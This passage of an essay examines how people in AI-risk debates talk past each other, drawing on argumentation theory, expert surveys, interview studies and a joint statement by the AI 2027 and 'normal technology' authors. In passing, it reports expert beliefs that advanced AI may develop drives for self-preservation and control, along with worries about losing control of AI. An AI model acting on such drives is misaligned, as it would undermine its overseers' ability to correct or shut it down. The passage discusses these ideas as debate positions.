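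Lewiński and Aakhus also propose, as a general standard, that the parties to a polylogue should explore and debate all the relevant alternatives. In *Argumentation in Complex Communication*, a review of their book, Aikin and Grosu (2025) find two problems with the theory of reasons behind this standard. One is that it makes reasons too fragile. Marjorie sees Colin brushing his teeth at 2 a.m. and concludes that he came home late. If Colin suggests the next morning that she dreamed it, then under this theory her evidence no longer rules out every alternative, which gives Colin too much power. Similarly, somebody in a debate about AI can always add another danger, but a good answer about misuse doesn't fail just because a listener then brings up job loss.

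The other problem is that a position can win by luck, because the alternatives happen to be easy to rule out. Asked whether the capital of Yukon is New York City, Amsterdam, São Paulo or Whitehorse, most people can eliminate the first three, but that supports Whitehorse only if the list includes the right answer. Similarly, refuting predictions of an AI takeover and of AI-assisted terrorism doesn't show that AI is harmless, because it could cause harm in other ways.

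Lewiński argues in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy* that some apparent straw men are reasonable moves in a dispute about what words mean. When Whittaker objected to the idea that present harms were not "existential", she may have been making such a move by arguing that the word should cover threats to particular groups as well as to humanity.

### Six positions

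*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes two camps that often oppose each other despite some shared concerns. The AI ethics community focuses on immediate harms, and the AI safety community on existential threats. Alignment work, which tries to make AI act according to human values, sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of one of the other two.

Two camps are too few to show who is likely to be mistaken for whom. A slightly more detailed map has six positions, and one person can hold several of them. Three are the familiar worries about misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. The others are:

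- **Present harms:** AI already harms people, and talk of future catastrophe distracts from that.
- **Gradual change:** AI will matter a great deal, but it will spread slowly enough for people to adapt.
- **Acceleration:** falling behind or losing AI's benefits is the greater danger, so governments should remove obstacles.

Of the 15 possible pairs, these six seem especially easy to merge. Nobody appears to have counted how often each pair is merged, so this judgement is based on exchanges like those in the Senate and at the Munk Debate.

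| Merged positions | What they share | A question that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and loss of control | Fear of catastrophe, and support for safety tests | Does a person or the AI system cause the harm? |
| Misuse and concentration of power | People use AI against other people | Could the system's lawful owner be the culprit? |
| Present harms and loss of control | Support for regulating AI companies | Is today's AI already dangerous enough? |
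| Present harms and acceleration | Impatience with talk of extinction | Should there be more regulation or less? |
| Loss of control and acceleration | Expectation of extremely powerful AI | Should companies slow down? |
| Gradual change and acceleration | Doubt that a catastrophe is near | Will AI transform the economy within ten years? |

The organisers of the 2023 pause letter blurred the third pair by citing work on biased language models to support a warning about "human-competitive intelligence". Gebru and her co-authors came close to merging the fifth pair by dismissing utopia and apocalypse together as fantasies. Both involve very powerful AI, but the people who fear the apocalypse usually want to slow AI development.

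*Argumentative Polylogues in a Dialectical Framework* (Lewiński and Aakhus, 2014) identifies two common ways of simplifying a polylogue, or many-sided debate. An analyst can sort everyone into two main camps or split the argument into separate two-person exchanges. Koçak and colleagues did the latter when they paired podcast guests whom Lex Fridman had interviewed separately. Their method can show whether two guests' conclusions conflict, but not whether a guest had confused one opponent with another.

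### What the venue does to a reply

Every venue makes some mismatches more likely and others easier to correct.

| Venue | Effect on a reply | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional hearing | Each senator has a few minutes, and the next may change the subject | Letting another witness point out an unanswered question |
| Podcast | The guest has plenty of time but often no opponent | Inviting an opponent, or reading out an opponent's exact words |
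| Opinion article | The writer chooses the opponent and can combine several people into one | Naming and quoting one person |
| Staged debate | People with many positions have to take one of two sides | A precise motion, and separate votes on the danger and the remedy |
| Social media | The reply may reach people who never saw the original warning | Including the warning along with the reply |

Short rounds at hearings explain some unanswered questions, but not all. In 2023, after Sam Altman vaguely described his worst fear, Richard Blumenthal thanked him and the next senator took over. Two years later, Altman answered Brian Schatz's questions in writing and still didn't say whether he agreed that shareholders' interests could conflict with the public's.

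When a podcast has one guest, the host has to stand in for everyone who disagrees. Fridman raised biological weapons in his hours-long interview with Yann LeCun, but a specialist could have asked harder questions. Some podcasts bring opponents together. On the Limitless Podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI to transform the world very soon, talked with Arvind Narayanan, who doesn't, for over an hour with two moderators.

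Opinion articles are prone to the mistake of taking different premises from different members of a party, which Augustus De Morgan warned about. Suppose that 60% of people who warn about AI expect superintelligence within ten years, 60% think nobody could control it and 60% want a pause. A columnist could accurately call each one a majority view and then attack a "typical" believer who holds all three. Depending on how the views overlap, anywhere from none to 60% of these people could hold all three.

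One advantage of a staged debate is that the opponent is there to object. A yes-or-no motion isn't a false dilemma if the question has only two answers, but people are mistaken to assume that everyone on one side agrees about everything else, such as whether to pause AI development.

Arguments can also change subject as they move between venues. One that began with Jack Clark's conference speech and continued in Sacks's reply on X and Anthropic's company statement shifted from AI systems that nobody fully understood to Anthropic's conduct. *Measuring the Machine* notes that debates between the ethics and safety communities on social media, at conferences and elsewhere can quickly turn into personal confrontations.

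These comparisons rest on a handful of exchanges. A better test would put the same question to the same people in several venues.

### Whether experts know the arguments

Some replies may miss the concern because the speaker has never encountered the argument for it. Field emailed a survey about AI risk to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, about two thirds were academic researchers and 9% worked on AI safety.

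Field asked how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Yoshua Bengio had used this argument before the Munk Debate. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (The abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, but in the results 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.)

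Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Among experts who knew that term, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

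Even that difference doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read the literature, and safety researchers need its vocabulary for their work. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although most of the experts didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

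Field tried to directly test how reading affects opinions. Each participant read one randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, but only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading one short passage is also a weak substitute for knowing a subject.

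Field divides the experts' beliefs into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The beliefs within each cluster do correlate, but many experts don't fit neatly into either. For example, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone who replied to these experts as if they saw no danger would be arguing against a view they don't hold.

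### Avoidance and honest disagreement

Unfamiliarity can't explain why Altman didn't correct Blumenthal's reading of Altman's own blog post. Speakers sometimes have reasons to avoid a question: a chief executive may not want to predict a disaster that the company might cause, or to admit that its owners' interests differ from everyone else's. But having such a reason doesn't show that a speaker avoided a particular question on purpose.

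People also avoid hard questions when no audience is watching. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) asked AI professionals in interviews whether their goals or values ever conflicted. Some denied that there were trade-offs, or talked only about how their goals supported each other, even after follow-up questions. One replaced the interviewer's word "sacrifice" with "priority in terms of urgency". They may have wanted to look good to the researchers, but they had far less at stake than a Senate witness. They may have avoided the question just because it was difficult.

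A third possibility is that the speaker understands the concern but thinks another one matters more. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than "evil AI destroying humanity". That is a reasonable opinion about priorities, but it would be a poor reply to someone who asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk also suggests that people can still honestly disagree after listening to each other carefully and at length.

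A moderator could try to tell these explanations apart by asking the speaker to restate the concern before replying. A speaker who restates it wrongly may not know the argument, or may have confused two opponents. One who restates it correctly and then explains why another issue should take priority is disagreeing openly. One who restates it correctly but keeps changing the subject is more likely to be avoiding it.

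### How frames form and change

Anthis and colleagues studied frames, which are shared ways of interpreting a subject. They interviewed 30 people in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times, so the 57 interviews covered 44 people. The researchers also used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts.

One paper found three main debates about AI: whether it should follow rules from human experts or learn from data, whether it is more like a tool or a coworker, and whether to slow down or speed up its development.

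People often frame a concern by comparing it to something familiar. Deepak, a data scientist from India, compared the power of AI companies to that of colonial Britain, which bought cheap Indian cotton and sold the finished goods back to India. His comparison combined worries about economic exploitation, manipulation and dependence on a few companies. A reply that addressed only exploitation would leave the other two worries unanswered.

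Frames also leave out distinctions. Researchers have treated the machine's independence as separate from the user's, but the people in this study mostly placed AI on a single scale from tool to coworker. On that scale, "it's only a tool" sounds like a complete answer, even to a worry about misuse.

A warning can lose its second half in the same way. Anthis and colleagues suggest that "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" may reach investors as "Superintelligence is coming" and encourage them to build it. Their best-known example is Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is a prominent advocate of slowing AI development because of the risk of extinction.

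People who discussed the ethics of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, rarely both. That may lead listeners to assume that anyone who mentions a risk opposes the technology.

An individual's frame can change too. In 2021 Simon, who sold AI tools for customer service, said that nobody was fully accountable for AI systems because people built them in layers. In 2023 he said that a computer was only as biased as the data people put into it. He may have believed both all along, but his focus had shifted from the people who built the systems to the data.

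According to Anthis and colleagues, frames are easier to change while a subject is unsettled. Films have given people a lasting picture of humanlike machines, but the interviewees still had no agreed name for a chatbot, calling it anything from an assistant to an "early proto-entity". The researchers say they didn't measure causal effects, so the study doesn't show that frames cause people to misunderstand each other. They also worked only with English texts and interviews.

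### Opponents who wrote down what they shared

Two widely read works from April 2025 seem to contradict each other. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and others described how AI might soon automate AI research and then rapidly become superhuman. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI's effects to spread gradually, as those of electricity and the internet did.

That July, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, drafted a list of what they agreed on, and the others revised it until they were satisfied it represented their views. They published it on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), with 11 points of agreement.

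Much of the agreement depends on "strong AGI," meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well and more cheaply.

| Subject | What they agreed on | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is a normal technology | It is before strong AGI, but it won't be if strong AGI arrives within ten years | Whether strong AGI will arrive that soon |
| Tests of AI's abilities | AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing tests | How well the scores predict performance in real jobs |
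| Alignment | It is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the only defence | Whether other means of control would work on superhuman AI |
| AI that automates AI research | Doing this in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would cause an explosion in AI's abilities |
| Policy | AI developers need independent audits, and current AI must not control critical systems | Whether AI might one day deserve such responsibilities |

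The two groups mostly stopped disagreeing over the word "normal" once they specified which AI they meant. One group had been thinking mainly about AI before strong AGI, and the other about what comes after. They also disagreed less about policy, since people with either view of the future could support audits and whistleblower protections.

The disagreement about AI improving itself remained. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an earlier reply from the *AI 2027* side, AI Futures Project called its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". It expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which their arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think a lack of real-world data and other outside obstacles would slow the loop. They had also explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*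 why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and the joint article doesn't offer one.

The exercise covered only some of the positions in the debate. Its participants mostly disagreed about gradual change and loss of control, and nobody represented people who put present harms first or want to speed up AI. Unlike most opponents, they were also willing to spend months working together.

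Some of the common ground has not lasted. In November 2025, both sides thought the world would probably look much the same in early 2029, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. By late 2026, AI had already solved famous open problems in mathematics. The AI Futures Project had sharply shortened its forecasts and expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. Unless Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views as much, participants in a workshop held today would probably find the near-term disagreements that they could not find at the first one.
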